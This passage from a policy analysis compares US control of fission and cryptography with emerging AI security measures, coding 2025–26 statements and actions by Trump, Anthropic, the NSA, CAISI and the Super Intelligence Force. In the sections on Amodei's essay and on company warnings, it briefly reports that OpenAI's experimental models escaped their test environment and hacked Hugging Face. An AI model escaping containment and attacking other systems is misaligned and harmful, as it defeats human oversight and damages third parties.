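The government relaxed its controls on encryption exports in stages. In 1996 it moved most of them from the State Department to the Commerce Department. The licensing staff moved too, and the Justice Department gained a role, so this was less of a return to ordinary trade policy than it looked. Companies could then export stronger products for two years if they promised to build in a way for the authorities to recover keys. In September 1998 the government allowed freer export of products with keys of up to 56 bits,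 and on 14 January 2000 it stopped treating key length as a major factor. After that, most retail products needed only a one-time review, though sales to foreign governments remained under tighter control.

Knowledge outside government made control difficult, but it cannot explain the timing, because strong methods had been public since the 1970s and export control remained effective for years afterwards. Demand grew in the 1990s because internet commerce needed encryption, and foreign companies were ready to supply it. Computer companies earned 50% to 60% of their revenue from exports, according to Government Executive's *Keys to the Code* (1997), and the head of one encryption firm warned, "We're going to be exporting jobs, not cryptography". Programmers were also sharing source code, the human-readable text of a program, across borders, which left no single manufacturer to regulate. The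 armed forces also wanted change because they hoped to save money by buying commercial products with good security.

The courts added pressure but did not settle whether the First Amendment protected the electronic publication of encryption code. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, argued that it did. He won in a district court and in 1999 before an appeals court, which then withdrew its opinion to rehear the case. The government issued the new export rules before the rehearing and persuaded the court that there was nothing left to decide. Congress probably mattered more. A bill to free encryption exports had passed five House committees and was heading to the floor when the administration announced in September 1999 that it would relax the rules. By acting before Congress did, the administration kept its legal power to tighten them again.

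The change lasted even after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Weeks later, Senator Judd Gregg called for new controls on encryption, but neither the Bush administration nor other members of Congress joined him, and he dropped the idea.

### What the two cases show about the test

The five indicators appeared in a different order in each case.

| Indicator | Fission | Cryptography |
|---|---|---|
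| Speech | 1935–39: Szilard warns physicists, then helps to warn the president | 1977–79: Meyer's letter, then Inman's public appeals for control |
| Personnel | 1939: a government committee on uranium; 1942: the Army takes charge | 1977: the NSA arranges to review grant proposals |
| Procurement | 1942: the Army directs the bomb project | 1994: federal agencies may specify Clipper in contracts |
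| Classification | 1940: scientists censor themselves; 1946: Restricted Data | 1978: two secrecy orders, both lifted that year |
| Export rules | 1946: penalties for disclosures that would help a foreign nation | After 1945: encryption treated as a munition; relaxed 1996–2000 |

The four questions bring out the difference in outcome.

| Question | Nuclear weapons information | Cryptography |
|---|---|---|
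| What is the named threat? | A German bomb, then foreign access to American secrets | Foreign codes that the NSA could not break; in the 1990s also terrorists, drug dealers and paedophiles |
| How far beyond defence use? | Anyone who has the information, including private scientists and magazines | Some inventors, every exporter of encryption and, indirectly, customers at home |
| What procedure does it bypass? | Normal freedom to publish; no official has to justify the secrecy | Normal patent grants; ordinary commercial export rules |
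| Does it last and spread? | In force since 1946 | Secrecy orders on the two devices lasted months; strict export limits lasted decades |

Nuclear weapons information is fully securitized, because Congress passed a permanent statute that controls the knowledge itself, whoever holds it. Cryptography was only partly securitized. Security officials gained power over the sale of products abroad and used it to shape civilian products at home. They never gained power over what researchers could publish, and the executive could loosen the export rules without a new law. Technology's Stories' *Regulating Contested Reality* draws a similar contrast, noting that the NSA had no legislation behind its demands for limits on research, which left it vulnerable when the public objected.

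Several early signs would have misled an observer. Scientists agreed to voluntary review in both cases, but it preceded full state control of fission and faded in cryptography, so on this evidence voluntary review has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Official inaction was also a poor guide, since the government declined to censor fission research in April 1940 but was running a vast secret project two years later. Meyer's letter and the two secrecy orders caused alarm but led to no lasting control over research, while the decades-old munitions rule drew less notice at first but had a large effect.

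The NSA also hid some of its influence. In 1979 Inman called it "totally false" that the agency had weakened the Data Encryption Standard, a code that the government recommended for commercial use. Corrigan-Gibbs reports that declassified documents later showed the agency had pressed for a 48-bit key and settled for 56 bits. A public denial from an agency with a stake in the matter therefore deserves little weight.

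Two cases are too few to estimate precise likelihoods, and the Second World War complicates the comparison. Fission became a practical military question while Germany was conquering Europe, whereas the encryption disputes began in peacetime. Without the war, fission might have turned out more like cryptography.

### How far the comparison extends to AI

Writers on AI have mostly looked to nuclear history for lessons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do so. These writers note that both technologies have civilian and military uses, began with scientific breakthroughs and could cause harm on a global scale. They also see large differences. AI is software and spreads easily, private companies lead its development, and progress is faster. No event has produced the kind of agreement about AI's dangers that followed the bombing of Hiroshima.

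Hatz argues that the analogy can be useful despite these differences, for example by showing which policies would fail. This is a sound defence of using nuclear history to think about policy, but it gives less support to a forecast that AI will follow the same path. That forecast depends on the conditions that made nuclear control possible. During the war, the state was the bomb's only customer and controlled the project that built it. Frontier AI has private owners and a large civilian market. Encryption also had both by the 1990s, and they helped to defeat attempts to control it.

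Cryptography is an imperfect guide too. In the early 1980s the field had only a few dozen researchers and produced fewer than 100 papers a year, and the NSA knew the subject well enough to judge the papers. Wallerstein warned that other sciences did not meet these conditions, so a review system that worked for cryptography might not work for them. AI research is far larger, which makes publication even harder to control.

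In one respect, however, AI may be easier to control than encryption was, because training a frontier model takes large numbers of advanced chips and a few companies dominate their supply. Some of the works that Hatz reviews compare chips to the uranium and plutonium that nuclear inspectors track. But chips are not radioactive and are harder to detect, and anyone can copy a trained model once its weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, are public. A government could therefore have strong control over a model that runs only on its developer's servers, as it would over a guarded facility, but almost none over a model whose public weights can be copied like encryption source code.

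The time scale also differs. Export limits on encryption lasted for decades, and a restriction of a few months would have been minor. Developers now replace frontier models within months, so one that short could cover most of a model's commercial life. An observer should compare how long a control lasts with the model's commercial life, and check whether officials apply it again to the next model.

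## Reading what officials and companies say

Alarmed statements came early in the histories of both fission and cryptography, but only fission research came under lasting control. Statements about AI are no better as forecasts, but they show which danger a speaker wants others to accept as real and what the speaker wants done about it. An observer who records both can later compare them with what governments did.

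### Coding a statement

The coder records five things: who is speaking, what the speaker says is in danger, what endangers it, what measure the speaker demands, and who must accept that measure. A long text may contain several claims, and each needs its own entry. Four statements about US policy show how much the answers can differ.

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) groups frontier AI with nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous pathogens, because the worst accident or attack in any of them could kill thousands of people within months. Ortega, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, wants developers to write a "national security case", a structured argument that a model poses no such danger, before releasing it. They would have 24 hours to report any event that weakened the argument, and a government agency could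 then order them to improve their security. Each part has a precedent in American civil regulation, such as the investigation of plane crashes, so despite its title the paper proposes rules much like those airlines already follow. The coder should still note whether a civilian regulator or an intelligence agency would hold the powers.

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, published a paper with a more alarmed tone on 15 May 2026. In *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, Mahmood (2026) calls the release of new models "national security events". He warns that rivals may overtake the United States, that foreign spies can steal models from any major AI company, and that terrorists or hostile states may use AI for cyberattacks and biological weapons. He wants tighter export controls and a means to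 "potentially disable" dangerous foreign projects, but at home he wants faster adoption, less regulation of AI infrastructure and independent government testing. He also rejects "safetyism" and "doomerism", his names for earlier approaches that he thinks would have overregulated AI.

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) quotes his fear that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be "capable of taking over the entire internet". Amodei cited a July attack in which OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

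President Donald Trump answered two days later in a series of social media posts. He wrote that the idea of AI destroying humanity was "a HOAX" and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and said it pleased only China. RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) reports that he called opponents of the technology "Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers".

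| Speaker and date | What is in danger | What endangers it | Measure demanded | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ortega, 2025 | Thousands of lives | Misuse of AI, or loss of control over it | Safety case, incident reports, mandatory fixes | Federal legislators |
| Mahmood, 15 May 2026 | The United States and its lead in AI | Rivals, thieves, terrorists | Export controls, testing, faster adoption, action against foreign projects | The Trump administration |
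| Amodei, 12 September 2026 | The internet and the economy | Swarms of AI agents | Slower development, more government oversight | Other developers and governments |
| Trump, 14 September 2026 | American leadership in AI | China and domestic opponents of AI | No new limits on AI | The public |

Amodei describes the most sudden danger of the four, but a civilian regulator could do what he asks. Mahmood is calmer about AI itself but asks more of the security agencies. A researcher who rated the statements only by their level of alarm would wrongly conclude that Amodei's securitizes AI more than Mahmood's.

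In his posts, Trump denies that AI is a danger in itself, but he makes a different security claim when he treats any restraint as a gain for China and uses the language of treason against people who want it. The coder should enter these as two claims and give the second little weight unless a measure follows, since politicians often call their opponents traitors.

The speakers also differ in what they can do. A president can give orders to agencies. Amodei can slow down one company but has to persuade everyone else, and a policy researcher can only ask. It also helps to use Floyd's distinction and note beside the speaker's name whether the statement is a securitizing move or a request.

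Vague demands are the hardest to code. The Hoover Institution's *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* calls for a "national security agenda for AI" and says governments must be able to evaluate the dangers of powerful open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, before developers deploy them. That could mean a laboratory that tests models and publishes the results, or an office that can stop a release. When a text leaves this open, the coder should record the demand as unclear, and a second person should code the same text without seeing the first coder's answers.

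### What 25 American texts reveal

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, whose study is the source of the distinction between threat language and risk language, applied this kind of reading to a larger set of texts. They chose statements made through established channels by people or bodies able to influence public debate. They searched executive departments' websites for government documents that explicitly discussed AI alongside national security, technological risk or emerging threats, and kept those that offered mixed or contradictory views. They added statements from scientific groups and think tanks, and press articles mainly from CNN and *The New York Times*.

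They then marked passages with 30 codes, some taken from securitization theory and others added after a first reading. Software counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together. "Security" came up 1,367 times, "risk" 1,135 times, "regulation" 457 times and "threat" 383 times. The researchers read the passages behind the most frequent pairings to see what kind of argument each passage contained.

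Official language varied sharply between bodies. The table compares President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI with a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress. The figures are shares of all the codes in each document.

| Code | Executive order, 2023 | Commission report, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 20.32% | 3.34% |
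| Militarization | 1.60% | 10.67% |

The commission also mentioned China 696 times. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that security and defence bodies tend to use threat language, while civilian departments tend to describe risks they can manage. Two of the 25 texts did neither. In one of them, a 2024 State Department statement on AI and development, the researchers found no enemy, no military framing and nothing in need of protection.

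The comparison supports this conclusion only weakly, because the two documents came from different presidencies as well as different types of body. One dates from Trump's first term and the other from four years later, under Biden. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells consider the president's politics as an alternative explanation and find the evidence inconclusive. Trump's 2019 order on AI stressed the country's advantage over its rivals, but his 2020 order on the government's own use of AI mostly did not. Separating the two explanations would require texts from the same agencies under both presidents.

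Some codes may also reflect a document's subject more than its argument. "Militarization" made up 43.7% of the codes in a 2020 Congressional Research Service report, the highest share the study reports. That report was about AI and national security, so it would have discussed the armed forces at length whatever its author thought of the threat.

Scientists and technical experts mostly named humanity as the thing in danger. Buzan and Wæver call the attempt to build security policy around such a shared threat macrosecuritization. The experts still proposed different responses. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of 2023 ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, which Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class as threat language. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists, also warned of catastrophe but proposed technical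 research and an international governance regime, which the two researchers class as risk language.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells trace threat language to the perception of a race between great powers and to the habits of military institutions. They say that risk language spreads when civilian agencies already have regulations they can extend to a new problem, and that scientists promote the humanity-wide version, using their expertise to press governments and international organisations to act.

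The researchers say threat language can make the public more willing to accept drastic policies and can draw money and attention away from other problems. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence. In the most extreme case, the researchers imagine mass surveillance to stop people from developing dangerous technology. Although risk language can make insecurity seem permanent, they favour risk management as a step towards treating AI as ordinary politics.

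These consequences come from theory and earlier scholarship, since the study did not trace any statement through to a policy. It also has no evidence about audiences, so it can show securitizing moves but not whether anyone accepted them. With 25 texts divided among three groups, a single long report can change the totals considerably. The texts also predate Trump's second term. The study is most useful for showing that official language about AI was already divided before 2025, so an alarming passage from one agency is poor evidence of the whole government's view.

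### President Trump's words and his government's measures

Trump's public position on AI risk shifted less neatly between September and November 2026 than its apparent swing from denial to concern and back. On 13 September, the day before the "hoax" posts, he said that guardrails could be added, according to *Trump rejects calls to slow AI as Amodei urges global limits* (Ingham, 2026). On 22 September he told the United Nations that his government rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI but would watch the technology closely through the Department of Justice, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). A week later, after meeting technology executives, he called for "tremendous self-regulation", a phrase echoed in the headline of Raw Story's *Trump baffles with 'tremendous' claim after existential warning about AI* (2026).

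In the remark that drew most notice, Trump told CBS in an interview broadcast on 8 November that "I don't mind guardrails", so long as regulation did not put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026). Eleven days later he told Asian and Pacific leaders that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) notes that in the reported remarks he did not identify any new executive action, bill or rule to withdraw.

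The November interview is weak evidence that Trump had come to see AI as a grave threat. He had already accepted the idea of guardrails in September. CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026) records that his party had lost both the House and the Senate five days before the interview, and Reuters reports that he was open to working with Democrats on safeguards. He now needed Democratic votes, so he had good reason to sound flexible whatever he thought of the danger.

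Trump's government took its most forceful measures before he called the danger a hoax. ABC News reports that the Pentagon had by then tried to label Anthropic a security risk, and that the government had temporarily banned one of the company's more advanced models. Trump had also signed his main executive order on AI, in June. In the "hoax" posts, he took credit for stopping Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. He thus denied that AI threatened humanity while presenting Anthropic as a company his government had to restrain.

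Days before the speech against robust regulation, the Commerce Department also issued a rule requiring data centre operators in five countries to obtain American licences for advanced chips, to keep China from using computing power outside its borders. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) links the timing to a spying scandal around the chipmaker Nvidia, which had strengthened members of Congress who wanted tougher controls on China.

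The measures therefore did not follow the change in words. Someone coding only the speeches would have expected few restrictions in September, more in early November and fewer again by the end of that month. Trump's statements consistently expressed a fear of falling behind China, and the chip rule fits that fear. His opposition to regulation and his government's export controls are compatible if he means that Americans should build freely and rivals should not. The measures against Anthropic fit this reading less well, because they restricted an American developer.

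### The order to say "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September Trump also ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI. He signed the order after a White House summit where technology companies agreed to a separate accord (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The order left existing legal definitions unchanged for the time being (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*), but the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a new definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*).

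Under the five-part coding, the change of name is not a securitizing move, because it identifies no threat and restricts no developer. The new name still sounds like threat language, since AI researchers typically use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses human abilities, and many of them fear it. Trump used it as praise, saying on 4 December, "It's not artificial, it's super," although he added that it might sometimes be "too super" and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that".

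The renaming can mislead anyone who counts words. A search of federal documents for "superintelligence" will find a sudden increase after September 2026, even in texts about office software, while mentions of "artificial intelligence" will fall. Neither change would measure fear of the technology. The shift will also be uneven, because some agencies still write "AI", as *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found, even though Trump has called people who avoid the new term "the enemy". A researcher comparing texts from before and after the order should treat "superintelligence", "artificial intelligence" and "AI" as one term. The legal definition deserves more attention than the name, because Congress or an agency could later use the definition to decide which systems a restriction covers.

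### The dispute over national security framing

Writers disagree about whether to present AI as a national security issue. The best-known case in favour is Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI and later founded an AI investment firm, expected AI to begin automating AI research, which would rapidly produce superintelligence and give whoever controlled it a decisive military advantage. He argued that the United States had to build superintelligence first, and that the government would have to take charge because private laboratories could not protect their models from Chinese spies. He also argued that a lead of one or two years would let the United States pause for six months at the critical stage to make its systems safe, while a lead of one or two months would leave no time to do so.

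Mahmood reaches a similar conclusion without relying on superintelligence. He argues that models can already find thousands of software flaws, and that open-weight models match the best systems after about three months on average. Once a model's weights are public, neither the developer nor the government can limit their use. Defenders therefore have only a short time to prepare, and Mahmood doubts that the government can use that time well without a strategy already in place.

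Opponents draw on Nathan Sears's doctoral thesis, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure* (2023). Sears studied attempts to make states treat nuclear weapons, biological weapons, damage to the ozone layer, climate change, AI and other dangers as threats to all of humanity. Some, such as those on ozone and biological weapons, partly succeeded. Others failed, which Sears attributed to great powers putting their own security first. In 1946, for example, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, but the Soviet Union would not give up building a bomb while the Americans kept theirs, and each country came to see the other as a greater threat than the weapon.

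Aschenbrenner's essay is open to the argument that national security framing helps create the race it describes. He mentions "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times, and he dismisses a pause in development with hardly any discussion. If governments accept that survival depends on winning, they will find it hard to slow down even when they are ahead. The Manhattan Project continued after Germany's bomb programme had failed, and many of the scientists who later argued for restraint lost their influence. The framing could also provoke a war, because a country that believed a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage might attack the rival's data centres first. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also raise this danger.

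This critique has weaknesses. Sears counts an attempt as a failure when states respond too weakly to reduce the danger, so failure leaves the danger in place by definition. The claim that needs evidence is that national framing causes the failure. A handful of historical cases can support that claim but cannot prove it, because rivalry between great powers might have produced both the framing and the failure. Critics also have to show that governments would accept the alternative. Some of Aschenbrenner's defenders think political opposition to AI safety is now so strong that security officials are the only people in government likely to act.

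The two kinds of framing do not always conflict. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that states first gave up biological weapons programmes for national security reasons and only later negotiated the treaty banning them. Similarly, a government that made its AI companies protect their models from Chinese theft would also make it harder for terrorists to obtain them. The effect depends on which threat the government has in mind, since rivals may cooperate against a shared danger but have no reason to help each other win a race.

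Much of the disagreement is about whether a country that gained a lead in AI would use it to work on safety. Aschenbrenner assumes it would, while his critics think security institutions would keep racing. The history of the atomic bomb supports the critics' view, though it is a single case and the bomb, unlike AI, was a weapon from the start.

### Do companies talk of danger to sell their products?

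Critics often say that AI companies exaggerate the danger because a product that could threaten civilisation sounds powerful and therefore worth buying. If so, their warnings would be better evidence about marketing than about security. An observer can treat this as a rival explanation and work out what it predicts.

A general statement that AI may be very dangerous is weak evidence either way, because the speaker risks almost nothing by making it, and a sincere executive and a cynical one might use the same words. Warnings that go against the speaker's interests are more informative. In September 2026 Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk all called for more government oversight, and Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". OpenAI had reported that its own experimental models had escaped their test environment and attacked another company,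 which is hard to explain as advertising. Mahmood adds that AI companies no longer give the public access to their best models, so they are turning away some customers. Trump made a similar point when he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy".

Each of these facts also has a commercial explanation. A slowdown that bound every developer would keep the leading companies ahead. Shares fell after the warnings, but ABC News attributes this to the prospect of weaker demand for chips and construction materials, so the loss fell largely on suppliers. Anthropic was not yet listed. When it listed two months after Amodei's essay, it raised a record $81.3 billion, according to Business Standard. The warnings did not scare investors away, though this doesn't prove that they attracted them.

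Reassurance can serve a company's commercial interests just as much as warnings can. Jensen Huang, then the chief executive of Nvidia, called the risks overblown and agreed with Trump that there was too much alarm. Nvidia sells the chips for new data centres and would lose business in a slowdown. An observer who discounts Amodei's warnings because of his financial interests should discount Huang's optimism for the same reason. Officials have interests too. A security agency may gain money and staff from a new threat, and a president may want to avoid blame for one.

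The evidence therefore counts against the simplest version of the marketing objection, that companies warn of danger only to impress customers. It counts much less against the version in which companies sincerely fear the technology and also prefer the rules that would suit them best. That possibility is a reason to look closely at the measure a company requests, especially who would enforce it and whether it would restrict the company as much as it restricts competitors.

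## Personnel and who holds authority

If the government gives a serving general power over an AI company's products, that is much better evidence of securitization than the company hiring a retired general. Hires are easier to see, because companies announce them.

### Why hiring from defence is weak evidence

Large suppliers to government routinely employ former officers and officials, who know how agencies buy things and often hold the clearances that classified contracts require. The US Government Accountability Office found that 14 large contractors employed about 1,700 former senior and acquisition officials of the Defense Department in 2019. Cloud companies recruit such people too. Keith Alexander, a former director of the NSA, joined Amazon's board in 2020, but his appointment gave the NSA no authority over what Amazon sold to the public.

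AI developers have another reason to hire such people, since foreign spies want to steal their models and former intelligence officers know how spies work. A developer would want that expertise under any of the three explanations, so a single hire has a likelihood ratio close to 1, as the military contract does in the worked example.

A large and sudden increase in hiring would be stronger evidence, but there appears to be no reliable count of moves between frontier AI developers and security agencies. A useful count would give former officials as a share of all staff, because the developers have grown so quickly. It would compare that share with the figure for a cloud or aerospace company that sells as much to the government, and separate people who sell to the Pentagon from people who choose research projects or approve releases. It would also count moves from industry into government separately,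 because they give industry a place in government without giving any agency a place in industry. One example is Trump's nomination of an executive of the software company Palantir to lead the government's civilian cyber defence agency, which is listed beside MeriTalk's *Army Plans Up to 6 Autonomous Resupply Agreements*.

### Directors, advisers and reserve officers

OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone to its board in June 2024, four months after he retired as director of the NSA. He also joined the board's safety and security committee, which later gained the power to delay a model's release. He was one of four members of that committee, which a computer science professor chaired. Because Nakasone had left government and owed his duties to OpenAI, his appointment is far weaker evidence of securitization than a serving NSA official's would be.

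In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve. They were Kevin Weil of OpenAI, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Shyam Sankar of Palantir, and Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI. Their unit, Detachment 201, was to advise the Army part-time on technology. The Army has long commissioned doctors and lawyers directly, though usually at a lower rank.

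The Army has commissioned executives before. In January 1942 it made William Knudsen, a former president of General Motors, a lieutenant general. The following month, American factories stopped making civilian cars on the orders of the War Production Board, a civilian agency. The board's orders were better evidence of whether the state had taken over the car industry than Knudsen's commission was.

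Anthropic set up a national security and public sector advisory council in August 2025. Its members included former senators Roy Blunt and Jon Tester and former acting defence secretary Patrick Shanahan. The Pentagon still tried to label the company a security risk in 2026, which suggests that the council did not give the defence establishment control of Anthropic.

| Case | Named threat | Reach beyond defence | Procedure bypassed | Lasts or spreads |
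|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nakasone at OpenAI | Cyberattacks | None by the state | None | Resembles earlier hiring by cloud companies |
| Army Reserve commissions | None from AI itself; the Army wanted technical skill | None | The usual path to senior rank | One small unit |
| Anthropic's advisory council | Rival states' progress in AI | None by the state | None | Depends on the company |

All three are ordinary defence engagement. Former officials may still make a company more secretive without any order from the state, as the Paris School would expect. Evidence of this would have to come from the company's later behaviour, such as a new restriction on publishing that those officials proposed.

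### Signs that carry more weight

Four other developments would be stronger evidence. In increasing order of strength, they are requiring security clearances for core research, limiting foreign employees, letting a security official veto a release, and moving decisions from civilian to intelligence bodies.

A security clearance is permission to see government secrets, which the government can refuse or withdraw. An aerospace company needs cleared engineers for its fighter jets but can build airliners without them. An AI developer that uses cleared staff to install a model on a military network is doing ordinary defence work. If the developer needed cleared staff to train the model it sells to the public, the government would be deciding who could do civilian research. The nearest US case is a proposal for clearances in some cryptography work.

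The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump issued in June 2026, is a milder step. It directs defence, energy and intelligence officials to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to protect advanced AI, which may include help with vetting staff. Since a company can decline the help and still chooses whom to hire, this is close to what the government already does for defence contractors. Vetting would be a much stronger sign of securitization if officials made it a condition of releasing a model. The memorandum also orders work on a reserve of outside AI experts whom the government could call on for national security problems. This gives officials more advice but no authority over the experts' employers.

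Limits on foreign staff are stronger evidence of securitization because they can remove trusted employees on the basis of nationality alone. Chip and aerospace companies have faced such limits for decades, so the relevant change is their extension to people who build commercial AI models. A Commerce Department directive extended them to Anthropic's foreign employees in June 2026.

A veto over releases affects every customer as well as the staff. On 6 December 2026 Axios reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models". The text, reproduced by interstice (2026), in *[Linkpost] The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. It doesn't name the models or say whether the companies could have refused. If the account is right, it matters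 more than all the board appointments combined, but it comes from a single report that identifies no source for the claim.

Transferring a decision can matter more than a veto because it settles who will decide every later case, but it matters little if the decision has no effect outside government. In his executive order of 2 June, Trump gave the director of the NSA the job of deciding which systems are covered frontier models, meaning those above a cyber-capability threshold set through a classified process. *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, which places technical experts in federal offices, notes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the civilian standards agency, only has to be consulted on the benchmark behind the threshold. OpenAI and others argued that a civilian agency should do the evaluations.

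Under the order, the Treasury, a civilian department, shares the lead on the benchmark and on the scheme through which developers can show models to the government before release. An intelligence official gained a decision about commercial products, but the decision's formal consequences were small because developers may stay out of the scheme. However, RUSI, a British defence think tank, warns in *Gatekeeping the Frontier* that a government can command what a company has so far offered voluntarily.

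### From the AI Safety Institute to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which lost influence to the NSA in the June order, is a small office within NIST. The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced its new name and mandate on 3 June 2025 (US Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025).

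Much of the mandate concerns security. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) quotes Lutnick's plan to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" and to study foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems. RUSI treats the change, along with the renaming of Britain's equivalent institute, as part of the securitization of frontier AI.

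Lutnick's explanation is evidence against securitization. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", as CIO Dive reports, and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. An official who wanted emergency powers over AI would be unlikely to call national security a pretext. The office also stayed inside NIST as industry's main point of contact for testing, according to NIST (2025), and its agreements with developers remained voluntary. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the same core mission under a new name. The 2025 change narrowed the focus of the tests towards security but gave no security agency authority over them.

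Events at the office in 2026 are more informative. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In August a senior NSA official said that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). By November CAISI still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and its staff were reporting to the White House (ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes concerns about its independence).

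The evidence only partly suggests that a civilian body is giving way to an intelligence agency. Horizon mentions reports and speculation in June that some evaluation work was moving from CAISI to the NSA, whose AI Security Center already worked with CAISI on tests. But when staff report to the White House, control has moved to the president's political advisers, who may want it for reasons unrelated to security. A government that only wanted to avoid embarrassing test results would also have stopped publication.

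Civilian testing also continued. In July NIST launched a new platform for grading AI models (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that in October Scale AI published a test of chemistry risks developed in partnership with the centre. According to the Axios account, when AI companies made unexpected progress on the mathematics behind encryption, they told CAISI as well as the NSA, whereas a full transfer would have excluded CAISI.

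### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal AI policy and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, head of the federal personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members.

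Trump did not say what powers his Super Intelligence Force would have (The News International, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). Stan reports that it had no statutory authority, no budget and no place in government (*Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). The Force adopted a charter on 15 October, which began a 120-day period for its work. It first asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models (Gold, *White House's AI task force gets to work*, 2026).

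| Case | Named threat | Reach beyond defence | Procedure bypassed | Lasts or spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, 2025–26 | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, adversaries' AI | Tests commercial models by agreement | None for companies; the public no longer sees results | Weakened since mid-2026 |
| NSA director's choice of covered models | Models with strong cyber capabilities | Commercial models, in a voluntary scheme | Published criteria | In force since June 2026; the NSA wants wider access |
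| Super Intelligence Force | Mainly the loss of American leadership in AI | Companies that signed a voluntary accord | None by legal power | 120 days, unless Trump extends it |

There is a good case that the Force only coordinates. Two of its four leaders run civilian agencies, and its members include the treasury secretary. *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) reports that it has concentrated on using existing law to make companies behave responsibly. On 3 December it agreed deadlines with company leaders for four goals of the accord the companies had signed in September, including hiring outside safety auditors by the end of the month. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes the accord as nonbinding. The same meeting produced January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan (2026), in *White House says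 AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Company-hired auditors are a familiar tool of financial regulation and give intelligence agencies no authority.

Clayton's career fits this reading. He chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, from 2017 to 2020, and later chaired the board of the investment firm Apollo Global Management, according to ODNI's *Jay Clayton Sworn In As Director Of National Intelligence*. The intelligence office he took over was also shrinking. When Trump chose him in June, an official said the president wanted to leave him a "scaled-back organization" to coordinate with the other agencies, according to Axios' *Trump picks Jay Clayton for Director of National Intelligence* (2026). Trump may simply have given a difficult job to a manager he trusted.

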